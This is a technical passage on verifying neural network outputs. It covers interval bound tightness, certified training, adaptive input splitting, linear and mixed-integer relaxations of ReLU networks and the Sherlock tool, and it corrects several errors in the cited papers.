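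In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), Mao, Müller and colleagues turn this observation into a general formula. They study deep linear networks, which have layers of weights but no activation functions. For an input box with radius vector ε, the smallest box around the true outputs has the radii

|W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε,

whereas the layer-by-layer calculation gives

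|W_L| ⋯ |W₂||W₁| ε.

The only difference is when one takes the absolute values. Multiplying the matrices first lets positive and negative contributions cancel, which can't happen if one takes absolute values first, because every contribution is then positive.

Applying the formula to the example of Xiang and colleagues, with the tanh functions removed, shows where the cancellation occurs. For the second output, the first input has a combined weight of 3.25 if contributions may cancel and only slightly more, 3.54, if they may not. The second input has a combined weight of 0.39 with cancellation and 2.71 without it. Its effects through the first and fifth hidden nodes almost cancel in the real network, but the layer-by-layer calculation adds their magnitudes.

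Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the smallest possible radius to the layer-by-layer radius. It is 1 when interval arithmetic is exact and close to 0 when its bounds are nearly useless. For the linear version of the example, the second output has a tightness of 0.58.

When the weights are random, tightness falls as layers get wider. Each entry of the product of two weight matrices is a sum over the d hidden nodes. If the terms have random signs, the typical size of the sum grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. For weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, Mao and colleagues show that the ratio of the expected true radius to the expected computed radius falls in proportion to 1/√d. At d = 500 the ratio is about 0.056, so the computed box is roughly 18 times too wide.

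Depth has a much stronger effect. For L layers with at least d nodes in each hidden layer, the ratio is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. Six layers with 500 nodes each would therefore give a box more than 5,000 times too wide on this measure. Making all the weights smaller would shrink both boxes by the same factor, so the ratio would not change. Mao and colleagues have formalised the proofs of the theorems in Lean, so a computer has checked every step.

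ReLU networks behave similarly. With two layers and many hidden nodes, the ratio is larger by a factor of about √2. This is consistent with roughly half the nodes in a random network being inactive, which leaves half as many terms to cancel. Mao and colleagues also found that tightness falls exponentially with depth in untrained ReLU networks.

Interval bounds also lose precision at a ReLU whose pre-activation can be either negative or positive. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that the true pairs of pre-activation and output lie on a bent line, but the two intervals allow every pair in a rectangle. According to the same paper, the bounds often become vacuous on deep networks, meaning too wide to prove anything.

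Even a moderate excess can prevent a proof. Mao and colleagues describe a small classifier that should prefer class 1 for all inputs in a square. The score of class 2 minus that of class 1 is at most −0.3, so the classifier is correct throughout the square. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 0.6 for this difference, so it cannot prove that the classifier is correct.

### Training a network for tight interval bounds

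The looseness depends on the weights, so training can reduce it. Certified training computes interval bounds for each example, uses them to derive an upper limit on the loss (the penalty for wrong answers) over a region around the example, and adjusts the weights to reduce this limit. Interval bounds suit this purpose because they take little compute and can be differentiated with respect to the weights. The idea also works outside classification. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) adds penalties based on interval bounds when training networks that will later serve as constraints in an optimisation problem.

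Training on interval bounds makes them much tighter. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and allowed every colour value to change by up to 2/255 of its full range. With adversarial training, which uses individual images altered to mislead the network, the tightness was 0.001, so the interval bounds were about a thousand times too wide. Training on interval bounds raised it to 0.803. For changes of up to 8/255, the tightness was 0.007 with adversarial training and 0.977 with training on interval bounds.

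The drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images, which fell from 81.2 to 63.0 per cent for the smaller radius and from 69.3 to 42.2 per cent for the larger one. Mao and colleagues explain this by working out when interval arithmetic is exact. In a two-layer linear network, it is exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. Networks without negative weights meet this condition, as do some others. If every weight is nonzero and the network has d inputs and d outputs, one can freely choose at most 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10. A network that comes close to meeting the same-sign condition can represent far fewer functions.

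Adding layers also helps less under this kind of training. When Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on interval bounds, the share of training images that interval arithmetic could certify peaked at 7 layers and then fell. Widening a 7-layer network kept raising this share, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

Training has worked best with interval bounds, even though they are the loosest. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity. Tighter bounds create a harder optimisation problem, which the training program solves less well.

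Newer methods limit the loss of accuracy by combining interval bounds with adversarial training. SABR computes intervals for only a small part of the allowed region, around an altered image that misleads the network. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the interval loss and the adversarial loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned these methods and plain interval training in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and compared the results with those of CTBench, a 2025 benchmark. The table gives CIFAR-10 figures in per cent. Accuracy is measured on unaltered images, and certified accuracy is the share of images for which a verifier proved that no allowed change leads to a wrong label.

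| Training method | Radius | Accuracy, CTBench | Certified, CTBench | Accuracy, Kaulen and colleagues | Certified, Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 2/255 | 67.49 | 55.99 | 69.18 | 55.99 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 77.86 | 63.61 | 80.15 | 64.44 |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82 | 64.41 | 79.87 | 64.54 |
| Interval bounds only | 8/255 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 56.06 | 34.26 |
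| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 54.18 | 35.27 |

At the smaller radius, the mixed methods are clearly better on both measures. At the larger radius, they are somewhat more accurate than plain interval training on unaltered images but certify no more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

All these figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing the training settings by their results on the test images. When they chose the settings on separate images instead, every method had a worse trade-off between accuracy and certified accuracy at the smaller radius.

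The certified figures also depend on a complete verifier, which Kaulen and colleagues ran for up to 1,000 seconds, rather than on interval arithmetic alone. The verifier matters most for the mixed methods, which leave the intervals looser. At 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.182 for SABR, against 0.803 for plain interval training. A slower method can thus prove a network robust even when its interval bounds are several times too wide.

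De Palma tries to recover more of the lost accuracy by using an adversarially trained network as a teacher. The new network learns to imitate the teacher's internal values while still training on interval bounds. He reports significantly better trade-offs on standard image benchmarks, and the new networks are much easier to certify than their teachers.

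## Dividing the input set into cells

Bounds computed layer by layer are often too wide to prove anything over the whole input set, but they tighten as the input region shrinks. Xiang and colleagues therefore cut the input set into small cubes, bound the network's outputs over each cube separately and combine the results. They call the cubes lattices, though "cell" is more common.

### Covering the input set

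A cell with centre xᵢ and radius δ contains every point x with ‖x − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ δ. The cells lie side by side and overlap only at their edges. Algorithm 2 uses every cell that touches the input set X:

```
OutputReach(F, X)
    choose δ and find all cells that touch X, with centres x_1, …, x_N
    Ỹ ← the empty set
    for each centre x_i
        y_i ← F(x_i)
        ε_i ← MaxSensitivity(F, x_i, δ)
        add to Ỹ every y with ‖y − y_i‖∞ ≤ ε_i
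    return Ỹ
```

The result Ỹ is a union of boxes in the output space, one for each cell, and it contains every reachable output. Any y in Y equals F(x) for some x in X. The cells cover X, so x lies in at least one of them, say the cell with centre xᵢ. Then x is within δ of xᵢ, so F(x) is within εᵢ of F(xᵢ), and y lies in the box for that cell.

The proof works for an input set of any shape, as long as the set is bounded. Cells at the edge may stick out of X, which can make Ỹ larger than necessary but never too small.

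Xiang and colleagues tried this on their small random network, with both inputs between 0 and 1. A radius of δ = 0.1 gives 25 cells, and 10,000 random outputs all fell inside the union of the 25 boxes. They then halved the radius three times. The table gives their timings and the margin that MaxSensitivity returns for a cell centred on (0.5, 0.5).

| Radius δ | Cells | Time | Margin around (0.5, 0.5) |
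|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.044 s | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.053 s | 0.355 |
| 0.025 | 400 | 0.086 s | 0.175 |
| 0.0125 | 1,600 | 0.251 s | 0.087 |

The time grows much more slowly than the number of cells, but only because these runs are short. Most of the first 0.044 seconds is probably fixed startup time. Going from 400 to 1,600 cells added 0.165 seconds, or about 0.14 milliseconds per additional cell, and at that rate the number of cells soon determines the total time.

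### How fast the excess shrinks

Each time δ halves, so does the margin, very nearly. This holds for any network whose activation functions have a limited slope. Let K be the product, over all layers, of the layer's largest sum of absolute weights and the steepest slope of its activation function. The same layer-by-layer multiplication as in the previous section gives

εᵢ ≤ K·δ.

If the centres xᵢ belong to X, every point of Ỹ lies within some εᵢ of a reachable output yᵢ, and so within K·δ of the true reachable set. If a centre lies outside X, its cell still contains a point of X, so the distance is at most 2K·δ. For the example network, K is about 7.67, so at the smallest radius the estimated output range extends at most 0.096 beyond the true range on either side.

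Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018) give a similar result for interval arithmetic in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, where the computed range is wider than the true one by at most K times the widest side of the cell. Their proof uses a lemma that can't be right as stated. It implies that interval bounds widen no faster than the network's Lipschitz constant allows, but the network tanh(x) − tanh(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and interval bounds of nonzero width. The theorem is still true, because one can prove it by following the width through the layers, as above.

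Using smaller cells doesn't make any one cell's margin more accurate relative to the true deviation. In the example, the margin around (0.5, 0.5) is nearly three times the true deviation at all four radii. The union becomes accurate only because the margins become small compared with the whole output range.

A deep network therefore needs much smaller cells. In the earlier example of 16 layers that each rotate the plane by 45 degrees, the computed box had sides 256 times too long. Correcting this only by dividing the input set more finely would take 256 times as many cells along each of the two axes, or 65,536 times as many in total.

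### How many cells a grid needs

A cell of radius δ has sides of length 2δ. If the input set is a box with sides s₁, …, sₙ, the number of cells is

N = ⌈s₁/(2δ)⌉ × … × ⌈sₙ/(2δ)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the unit square and δ = 0.1 this gives 5 × 5 = 25. The robotic arm's two joint angles each range over 60 degrees, or 1.047 radians, so δ = 0.02 gives 27 × 27 = 729.

In the box of all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1, each coordinate runs from −1 to 1, so the sides have length 2 and the count is ⌈1/δ⌉ⁿ. Xiang and colleagues give ⌈1/(2δ)⌉ⁿ, which would be correct for sides of length 1. With δ = 0.1 and two inputs, the correct count is 100 cells, but their formula gives 25. With ten inputs and the same δ, their formula is too low by a factor of 1,024.

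The number of inputs, n, appears in the exponent, so halving δ multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ. This is tolerable with two inputs, but with six inputs that each range from 0 to 1, the smallest radius in the table would require 40⁶ cells, or about 4 billion. Processing them at 0.14 milliseconds each would take about six and a half days, even for a network as small as the example.

A uniform grid is impractical for images. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If all of them may vary, the coarsest division has two cells per axis, which gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. A computer that could bound a billion cells per second would need more than 10²¹⁹ years, and this division would only reduce the excess by about half.

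### Splitting only where safety is in doubt

A uniform grid is just as fine in regions where the outputs are far from any danger as it is where they come close. Xiang, Tran and Johnson avoid this in their 2018 paper by letting the safety property decide where to cut. Their method, specification-guided bisection, works as follows:

1. Enclose the input set in one box, compute bounds on its outputs, and put the box on a list. Choose a tolerance, the width below which the method will not split a cell further.
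2. Take a cell off the list. If its output bounds don't touch the unsafe region, the cell is safe and needs no more work.
3. If they do touch it and the cell is wider than the tolerance, cut the cell in half. Compute output bounds for each half that touches the input set, and put it on the list.
4. If they touch it and the cell is already too narrow to split, stop and return "uncertain".
5. If the list runs empty, return "safe".

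The bounds come from ordinary interval arithmetic, the tight box of the previous section. (As printed, the formulas for a layer's bounds leave out the activation function, but the text makes clear that it belongs there.)

The network y = tanh(x) − tanh(x), with x between −0.5 and 0.5, gives a small example. Outputs above 0.23 or below −0.23 count as unsafe. For a cell from a to b, interval arithmetic gives the range ±(tanh b − tanh a). This is ±0.924 for the whole interval and ±0.462 for each half, both too wide. Of the four quarters, the outer two give ±0.217, which is within the safe limits. The inner two give ±0.245, so they are halved again, and all four resulting cells pass. The method ends with six cells, compared with eight if every cell were halved each time. The smallest cells are around zero, where tanh is steepest.

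This procedure always succeeds if every reachable output is at least some positive distance g from the unsafe region. A cell of width w has output bounds at most K·w wide, and these bounds contain at least one reachable output. So if K·w is less than g, the bounds can't touch the unsafe region. Any tolerance below g/K is therefore small enough, although one rarely knows g beforehand.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson tested the method on a random network with two inputs, two outputs and five hidden layers of ten nodes. Both inputs ranged from −5 to 5, and an output was unsafe if both its values were at least 1. Bisection proved the network safe with 4,095 cells in 21.45 seconds, while a uniform grid needed 111,556 cells and 294.37 seconds. Bisection therefore used 3.7 per cent as many cells as the grid but took 7.3 per cent as long. One reason for the difference is that bisection also computes bounds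 for every larger cell that it later splits. Producing N final cells takes N − 1 cuts and 2N − 1 sets of bounds, nearly two for each final cell.

On the robotic arm, the new method proved safety with 15 cells in 0.27 seconds, while the uniform grid had used 729 cells. This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. The 729 figure comes from the original paper, which used the looser bounds of MaxSensitivity, so some of the saving is due to better bounds for each cell. The original paper also reported only two radii for this task. A radius of 0.05, which gives 121 cells, failed and 0.02 succeeded, so a grid of intermediate size might have been enough.

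The third test used 20 × 20-pixel images of handwritten digits and a network with one hidden layer of 25 nodes. Only the nine pixels in the 3 × 3 square at the top left could change, each by up to 0.5 in either direction. For one image of a 2, the method proved after 512 bisections that no such change alters the label. Xiang, Tran and Johnson report the same result for all 5,000 images. With a 4 × 4 square, the network labelled an altered image as a 1, which rules out such a proof.

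The other 391 pixels stayed fixed, so only nine inputs had to be divided. Adaptive division avoids splitting easy regions into small cells, but it doesn't remove the exponential growth. If the outputs come close to the unsafe region along a whole surface in the input space, the method needs small cells all along that surface. A surface in an n-dimensional space has n − 1 dimensions, so the number of small cells still grows roughly like (1/δ)ⁿ⁻¹.

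### Splitting only where the range can still shrink

Specification-guided bisection requires the unsafe outputs to be specified. Sometimes one wants a tight output range without having a particular property to check, for example as input to another calculation. In *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) adapted the method for this case by using test runs in place of the safety property.

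The method first runs the network on sampled inputs from the input set and finds the smallest box containing the outputs. These outputs are all reachable, so any correct output range must contain this box. The method then bisects the input set as before, but uses a different test to decide whether to split a cell. If the cell's output bounds lie inside the box, splitting the cell can't improve the range, so the method keeps the bounds. If they extend outside the box, it splits the cell, unless the cell has reached the tolerance. The final output range is the union of the output bounds of all cells.

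This method uses the test runs only to find where more precision would be wasted, not as evidence of safety. A poor sample therefore makes the method slower but doesn't make its result wrong. The method gains precision only at the outer limits of the range. Inside them the union may be very coarse, because the method never refines a cell whose bounds fit inside the box. This makes it the wrong choice when the unsafe outputs lie in the middle of the range, surrounded by safe ones.

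As printed, the algorithm has an error that makes it unsound. It removes each cell from the list before examining it. If the cell's bounds stick out but the cell is too narrow to split, the algorithm stops and returns the bounds it has kept, together with those of the cells still on the list. The cell that made it stop is in neither group, so its outputs are missing.

The one-node network y = max(0, 10x − 9) shows how large the error can be. Suppose x ranges from 0 to 1, the tolerance is 0.1, and the largest sampled output is 0.8. Repeated halving produces the cell from 0.9375 to 1, whose outputs range from 0.375 to 1. These bounds extend beyond the sampled range, and the cell is narrower than the tolerance, so the algorithm stops halving it and drops it. The other cells give outputs of at most 0.375, so the algorithm returns the range [0, 0.375], while the true range is [0, 1].

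The fix is to add the cell's bounds to the result and continue with the rest of the list. Xiang and colleagues printed the same lines in the journal version. Their program may well work correctly, because its published result matches the result from a uniform grid to four decimal places.

That result is again for the robotic arm, with 1,000 test runs and a tolerance of 0.01. Both methods bound the position of the end of the arm between −12.0258 and 1.1173 in one direction and between 2.8432 and 14.8902 in the other. The grid took 4.4254 seconds with 16,384 cells, and the bisection took 0.1423 seconds with 397. This is a fairer comparison than the one with 729 cells. The grid has 128 cells per axis, and halving each side seven times, until it is below the tolerance, gives the same number. The smallest cells of the bisection should therefore be the same size as those of the grid, which would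 explain why the two ranges agree so closely.

| Task | Adaptive division | Uniform grid |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the random network | 4,095 cells, 21.45 s | 111,556 cells, 294.37 s |
| Safety of the robotic arm | 15 cells, 0.27 s | 729 cells |
| Output range of the robotic arm | 397 cells, 0.1423 s | 16,384 cells, 4.4254 s |

### Choosing which side to split

Neither bisection paper states which side of a cell to cut. The choice affects how fast the method runs and can determine whether it finishes. Both papers measure a cell by its longest side, so a method that never cuts that side will keep splitting cells without reaching the tolerance.

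The simplest rule is to cut the longest side. This ensures that every side eventually shrinks, but it uses no information about the network. Another rule is to estimate how much the output changes across each side, by multiplying the side's length by the slope of the output in that direction, and cut the side with the largest product. A third rule is to compute quick bounds for every possible cut and choose the cut with the best bounds.

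The small random network shows that an input with a large effect on the output is not always a useful one to cut. For example, the goal might be to prove that the second output stays above 0.2 on the same square as before, from 0.4 to 0.6. Interval arithmetic gives the following ranges for the uncut square and for the two possible cuts at 0.5.

| Cut | Lower half | Upper half | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
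| None | – | – | 0.148 to 1.072 |
| First input | 0.417 to 1.061 | 0.159 to 0.843 | 0.159 to 1.061 |
| Second input | 0.258 to 0.987 | 0.260 to 0.978 | 0.258 to 0.987 |

At the centre, the output's slope is about 47 times as steep along the first input as along the second. The slope rule therefore cuts the first input, which proves the property on only one half and barely tightens the union of the two halves' bounds. Cutting the second input instead proves the property with a single cut. The bounds were loose mainly because they were computed as if the second input could be 0.4 and 0.6 at the same time, and cutting that input halves the discrepancy. Most of the computed change along the first input is real, so cutting that input doesn't remove it.

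Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) compare rules of this kind in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. Branch and bound methods compute bounds on a region and split it if the bounds are inconclusive. Their verifier, PV, computes guaranteed limits on a probability, such as the chance of an unsafe output when the inputs follow a known distribution. It adds up the probability of the cells it has proved safe and, separately, of those it has proved entirely unsafe. The remaining cells only widen the gap between the two limits, so PV has a useful result at every stage.

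PV works on many cells at once and starts with the most probable ones. It bounds the network's output on each cell with CROWN, which encloses the network between linear functions and is usually tighter than interval arithmetic. PV can also split inputs that aren't continuous, for example by dividing an age range between two whole numbers or separating one category from the others.

Boetius and colleagues consider three rules for choosing the input to split. LongestEdge cuts the longest side. BaBSB tries each cut with interval arithmetic and chooses the one that brings either half furthest towards a decision, whether safe or unsafe. In the example above, it would cut the first input, because this gives one half a lower bound of 0.417. It would cut the other half along the first input again, and would need a third cut, along the second input, to complete the proof, making four cells when two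 would have been enough. The third rule uses BaBSB for most cuts but LongestEdge at every k-th level of splitting.

LongestEdge and the mixed rule guarantee that PV eventually reaches a decision, except when a quantity exactly equals its threshold. BaBSB has no such guarantee, because it may never split some input. Boetius and colleagues nevertheless found that BaBSB performed best in practice, with the mixed rule about as good, and used BaBSB for their main experiments. The mixed rule therefore seems the safer default, since it is nearly as fast and keeps the guarantee.

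In one test of whether a small network treats men and women alike, PV failed to finish within 15 minutes under any of the three rules. Boetius and colleagues suspect this happened because the boundary between the network's two decisions is complicated in a region where many inputs fall.

On a ten-year-old desktop processor, PV took an average of 21 seconds for a set of robustness problems on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. An earlier tool, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes on a more powerful machine. Boetius and colleagues also built eight harder problems from American income data, with one to eight inputs, and PV solved seven of them within an hour. None of their networks has more than eight inputs. For networks with hundreds of inputs, verifiers can split on the states of hidden nodes instead of dividing the input set.

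## Tightening node bounds with linear and mixed-integer programs

Smaller cells reduce the excess in an output range, but each layer still passes on a box that ignores the dependence between nodes. The linear programs in MaxSens use this box as their only constraint. If the constraints include every earlier layer, back to the inputs, the program accounts for nodes that depend on the same input.

A network with one input and two hidden nodes is enough to compare the methods:

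f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1.

Its output is 0 up to x = −0.5, rises to 0.5 at x = 0 and then falls to −0.5 at x = 1, so the exact range is [−0.5, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic puts the first hidden node between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1, which gives [−2, 1.5] for the output. For the output to reach 1.5, x would have to be 1 at the first node and at most 0 at the second.

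### The triangle relaxation

A linear program cannot contain a ReLU directly, because a ReLU is not linear. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced each one by three linear inequalities. Let p be the node's pre-activation and z its output, and suppose p is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The inequalities are

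z ≥ 0, z ≥ p and z ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l).

The linear constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Its area is −l·u/2, so halving both node bounds shrinks it to a quarter. If l and u have the same sign, the node is stable and needs no relaxation, because z always equals p when both are positive and 0 when both are negative.

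In the example, the pre-activation of the first node lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and that of the second between −1 and 1. The upper edges of the two triangles are therefore

z₁ ≤ 0.75(x + 1) and z₂ ≤ 0.5(x + 1).

For a given x, z₁ − 2z₂ is largest when z₁ is on its upper edge and z₂ is on its lower one. It then equals 0.75(x + 1) − 2·max(0, x), which peaks at 0.75 when x = 0. The minimum of z₁ − 2z₂ is −0.5, so the linear program returns [−0.5, 0.75]. The lower limit is exact, and the upper limit is 0.25 too high.

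The remaining excess arises because each triangle relaxes its node separately. At x = 0 the program sets z₁ to 0.75, although the real node outputs 0.5. For the same reason, identical nodes can take different values. For y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on the same interval, boxes give ±1 and the linear program gives ±0.5, while the true output is always 0.

### Two linear programs per node

The triangles need node bounds, and the linear programs produce better ones, so one can work through the network in order:

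1. Compute the bounds of the first hidden layer with interval arithmetic. They are exact if the inputs vary independently.
2. For each node of the next layer, minimise and maximise its pre-activation, subject to the input constraints, the weights and biases of all earlier layers, and the triangles of their nodes.
3. Build the triangles of this layer from the new bounds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the outputs.

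Tightening both bounds takes two programs per node. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 nodes, so its hidden nodes need 600 programs, or 500 if interval arithmetic handles the first layer. The programs grow with depth, since each contains every layer before it. Programs for the same layer are independent, so they can run in parallel.

Many of these programs are unnecessary. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, start with interval arithmetic at every node and use a linear program only if the sign of the pre-activation is still unknown. Once a node is known to be stable, tighter bounds on it cannot improve the formulation. Computing the bounds this way took an average of 3.44 seconds per image on a classifier of handwritten digits, compared with 7.66 seconds with linear programs from the start.

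Ehlers instead relaxes the whole network using interval bounds, minimises and maximises every node, builds tighter triangles from the results, and may repeat the process several times. If one works in layer order, a second pass changes nothing, because the later layers do not restrict the earlier ones. A condition on the output does restrict them, and Ehlers includes it in the programs.

Suppose that outputs of 0.6 or more are unsafe in the example. The upper limit of 0.75 doesn't settle whether any input is unsafe. Adding the constraint z₁ − 2z₂ ≥ 0.6 to the relaxed program leaves only inputs from −0.2 to 0.12. The pre-activation of the first node then lies between 0.3 and 0.62, so the node is active and its triangle reduces to the line z₁ = x + 0.5. In the next round the output can reach only 0.5, which contradicts the constraint and proves that no input is unsafe without dividing the input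 set. The bounds 0.3 and 0.62 assume an unsafe output, so they can't serve as node bounds for the whole input set.

Optimisation researchers still work on this technique, which they call optimisation-based bound tightening. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* cites work on its computational trade-offs in ReLU networks, on its use in certifying neural network controllers, and on a "rolling-horizon" way of decomposing the problem.

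### An exact encoding with binary variables

A mixed-integer program can describe a ReLU exactly by adding a variable that records the node's state. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017), by Lomuscio and Maganti, was an early use of this idea. Tjeng and colleagues encode each unstable node as

z ≥ 0, z ≥ p, z ≤ u·a and z ≤ p − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

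If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force z = p. If a = 0, the first and third force z = 0, and the second then requires p ≤ 0. Maximising and minimising an output under these constraints gives its exact range, which is [−0.5, 0.5] in the example.

Allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation again. The two upper limits on z, u·a and p − l(1 − a), are equal when a = (p − l)/(u − l). Their shared value is u(p − l)/(u − l), which is the triangle's upper edge. A solver starts from this relaxation and searches over the binary variables only where the relaxed answer isn't good enough.

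The constants l and u must be valid node bounds, because the inequalities also rule out any pre-activation outside them. Setting u = 0.5 for the second node of the example would exclude every x above 0.5, so the program would return the range [0, 0.5] and miss all the negative outputs. Interval arithmetic and linear programs are therefore safe ways to obtain the constants, but sampling is not.

Bounds that are too wide keep the encoding exact but can make it very slow to solve. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on the digit classifier, with every pixel free to change by up to 0.1. When they computed node bounds for the allowed changes to each image, solving the main program took 0.08 seconds on average, and the solver examined about 2 subproblems. When they used bounds valid for every possible image, solving took 56 seconds, with about 650 subproblems. Tight bounds also show that a large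 fraction of nodes are stable, which helped them verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLU nodes.

### Sherlock's local and global search

Sherlock, a program that Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, avoids maximising an output with one large mixed-integer program. It alternates between a fast search for better inputs and a slower search that can prove none remain. To find an upper limit with tolerance δ, it works as follows:

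1. Pick an input and run the network on it.
2. Improve the input by local search until the output stops rising. Call the output û.
3. Ask a mixed-integer solver for any input whose output is at least û + δ.
4. If the solver finds one, return to step 2 from there.
5. If it proves that none exists, return û + δ as the upper limit.

A ReLU network is linear over any region of inputs where the same nodes are active. Local search computes the slope at the current input and solves a linear program to find the best input in that region, which usually lies on the region's boundary. It then perturbs this input slightly to enter a neighbouring region, and repeats the step with the slope there.

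Suppose Sherlock starts at x = −0.8 in the example, with δ = 0.05. The output and slope are both 0, so local search cannot improve the output. The solver then looks for an output of at least 0.05 and might find x = −0.4, where the output is 0.1. The same nodes are active from −0.5 to 0, so one linear program moves the input to x = 0, where the output is 0.5. The solver then proves that no output reaches 0.55, and Sherlock returns 0.55.

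If u\* is the true maximum, the result is at least u\*, because the solver has ruled out higher outputs, and at most u\* + δ, because some input produces û. The loop must end, since û rises by at least δ each time. The lower limit works the same way with the signs reversed.

Sherlock's encoding uses one large constant M in place of l and u:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ p, z ≤ p + M·t and z ≤ M(1 − t), where t is 0 for an active node and 1 for an inactive one.

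The 2018 paper, *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, requires M to be larger than the greatest possible output of any node. This condition is too weak, because M must also be at least as large as the absolute value of the most negative pre-activation. Consider y = ReLU(10x − 9) + 2·ReLU(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1. Neither hidden node outputs more than 1, so M = 1.1 meets the paper's condition. But the first node's constraints then exclude every x below 0.79, and the program returns a maximum of 1 instead of the true maximum of 2, which occurs at x = 0. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, give the correct condition, that M must bound the absolute value of every pre-activation. Sherlock estimates M by interval analysis using matrix norms, which also bound negative values, so its published results are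 probably unaffected.

An M that is too large weakens the relaxation. When t can take any value between 0 and 1, the upper limits on z combine to z ≤ (p + M)/2. Setting M = 100 for both nodes of f raises the relaxed upper limit from 0.75 to 50.25, so the solver has to rely much more on search.

### Sherlock's results

In 2017, Dutta and colleagues trained six networks to imitate known functions of two variables. Five had a single hidden layer, with 100 to 1,000 nodes, and the sixth had six layers of 250. Sherlock took between 1.9 seconds and 9 minutes 48 seconds to find their output ranges. Reluplex took 1 minute 55 seconds and 13 minutes 58 seconds on the two smallest and exceeded the one-hour limit on the other four. Reluplex gives only yes-or-no answers, so they had to query it repeatedly with narrower intervals to find each range. They partly compensated by giving it a tolerance of 0.01,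 ten times Sherlock's.

Random networks were harder. With ten inputs, five layers of 50 nodes and half the weights nonzero, neither program solved any of 100 networks within 20 minutes. When only 5 per cent of the weights were nonzero, Sherlock solved 99 and Reluplex 32.

Dutta and colleagues also computed output ranges for a digit classifier, letting the pixels in a 5 × 10 block of one image vary. The correct label's score stayed above 9.62, and no other label's score could exceed 5.71, so such changes can't alter the classifier's label for that image.

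The 2018 paper tests Sherlock on 16 networks with 100 to 6,845 nodes, using a tolerance of 0.05, and compares it with solving a single mixed-integer program directly. On one processor core, the single program was faster on the smaller networks, where both methods were quick, but Sherlock was faster on all six networks with more than 1,000 nodes. The table shows five of those six.

| Nodes | Sherlock | Single mixed-integer program |
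|---|---|---|
| 2,292 | 8 min 11 s | 1 h 1 min |
| 2,340 | 17 min 12 s | 18 min 58 s |
| 3,057 | 1 h 7 min | 15 h 1 min |
| 3,822 | 5 h 57 min | timed out |
| 6,845 | 3 min 27 s | timed out |

Sherlock took less time on the largest network than on any other in the table. Local search happened to find the true maximum immediately, and the linear relaxation was tight enough to prove that no higher value existed. The number of nodes is therefore a poor predictor of an exact method's running time.

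This time, Reluplex only had to confirm the range that Sherlock had found. It did so for 6 of the 16 networks, more slowly than Sherlock, and stopped with an internal error on the other 10. Because these errors were failures of the prototype, they are little evidence of how well its algorithm would have scaled.

Sherlock supports only ReLU networks. The paper describes how to encode tanh and the logistic function as several straight pieces, each with an error margin. The result would still be sound, but no longer within δ of the true maximum.

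### Merging nodes to shrink the program

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal reduce the number of binary variables by merging nodes of the same layer before encoding the network. The merged network's weights and biases are intervals instead of single numbers. A merged node's bias interval runs from the smallest to the largest bias of its original nodes. The weight interval between two merged nodes runs from the smallest to the largest original weight, with both ends multiplied by the number of original nodes on the sending side. For example, if two nodes in one layer are merged, two nodes in the next layer are merged, and the four weights between them are 7, 10, 8 and 11, the merged weight is the interval from 14 to 22.

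The multiplication is necessary because the receiving node adds up its inputs. If two nodes each send the value 1 with weight 1, the total is 2, but a merged node with weight 1 would send only 1. In the proof of soundness, the merged node takes the average of the original values. With n original nodes, some weight between n times the smallest weight and n times the largest then reproduces the true sum.

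This argument requires the values to be nonnegative, although the proposition allows any real numbers. For example, values of 1 and −1 average to 0, so no weight on the average can reproduce a nonzero sum. ReLU outputs are never negative, but tanh outputs can be, so extending the method to other activation functions is less straightforward than Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal suggest. Their mixed-integer encoding also gets a lower bound by multiplying the lower ends of the weight intervals by the incoming values, which is wrong when those values are negative. Negative network inputs therefore need to be shifted first, and the biases adjusted to match.

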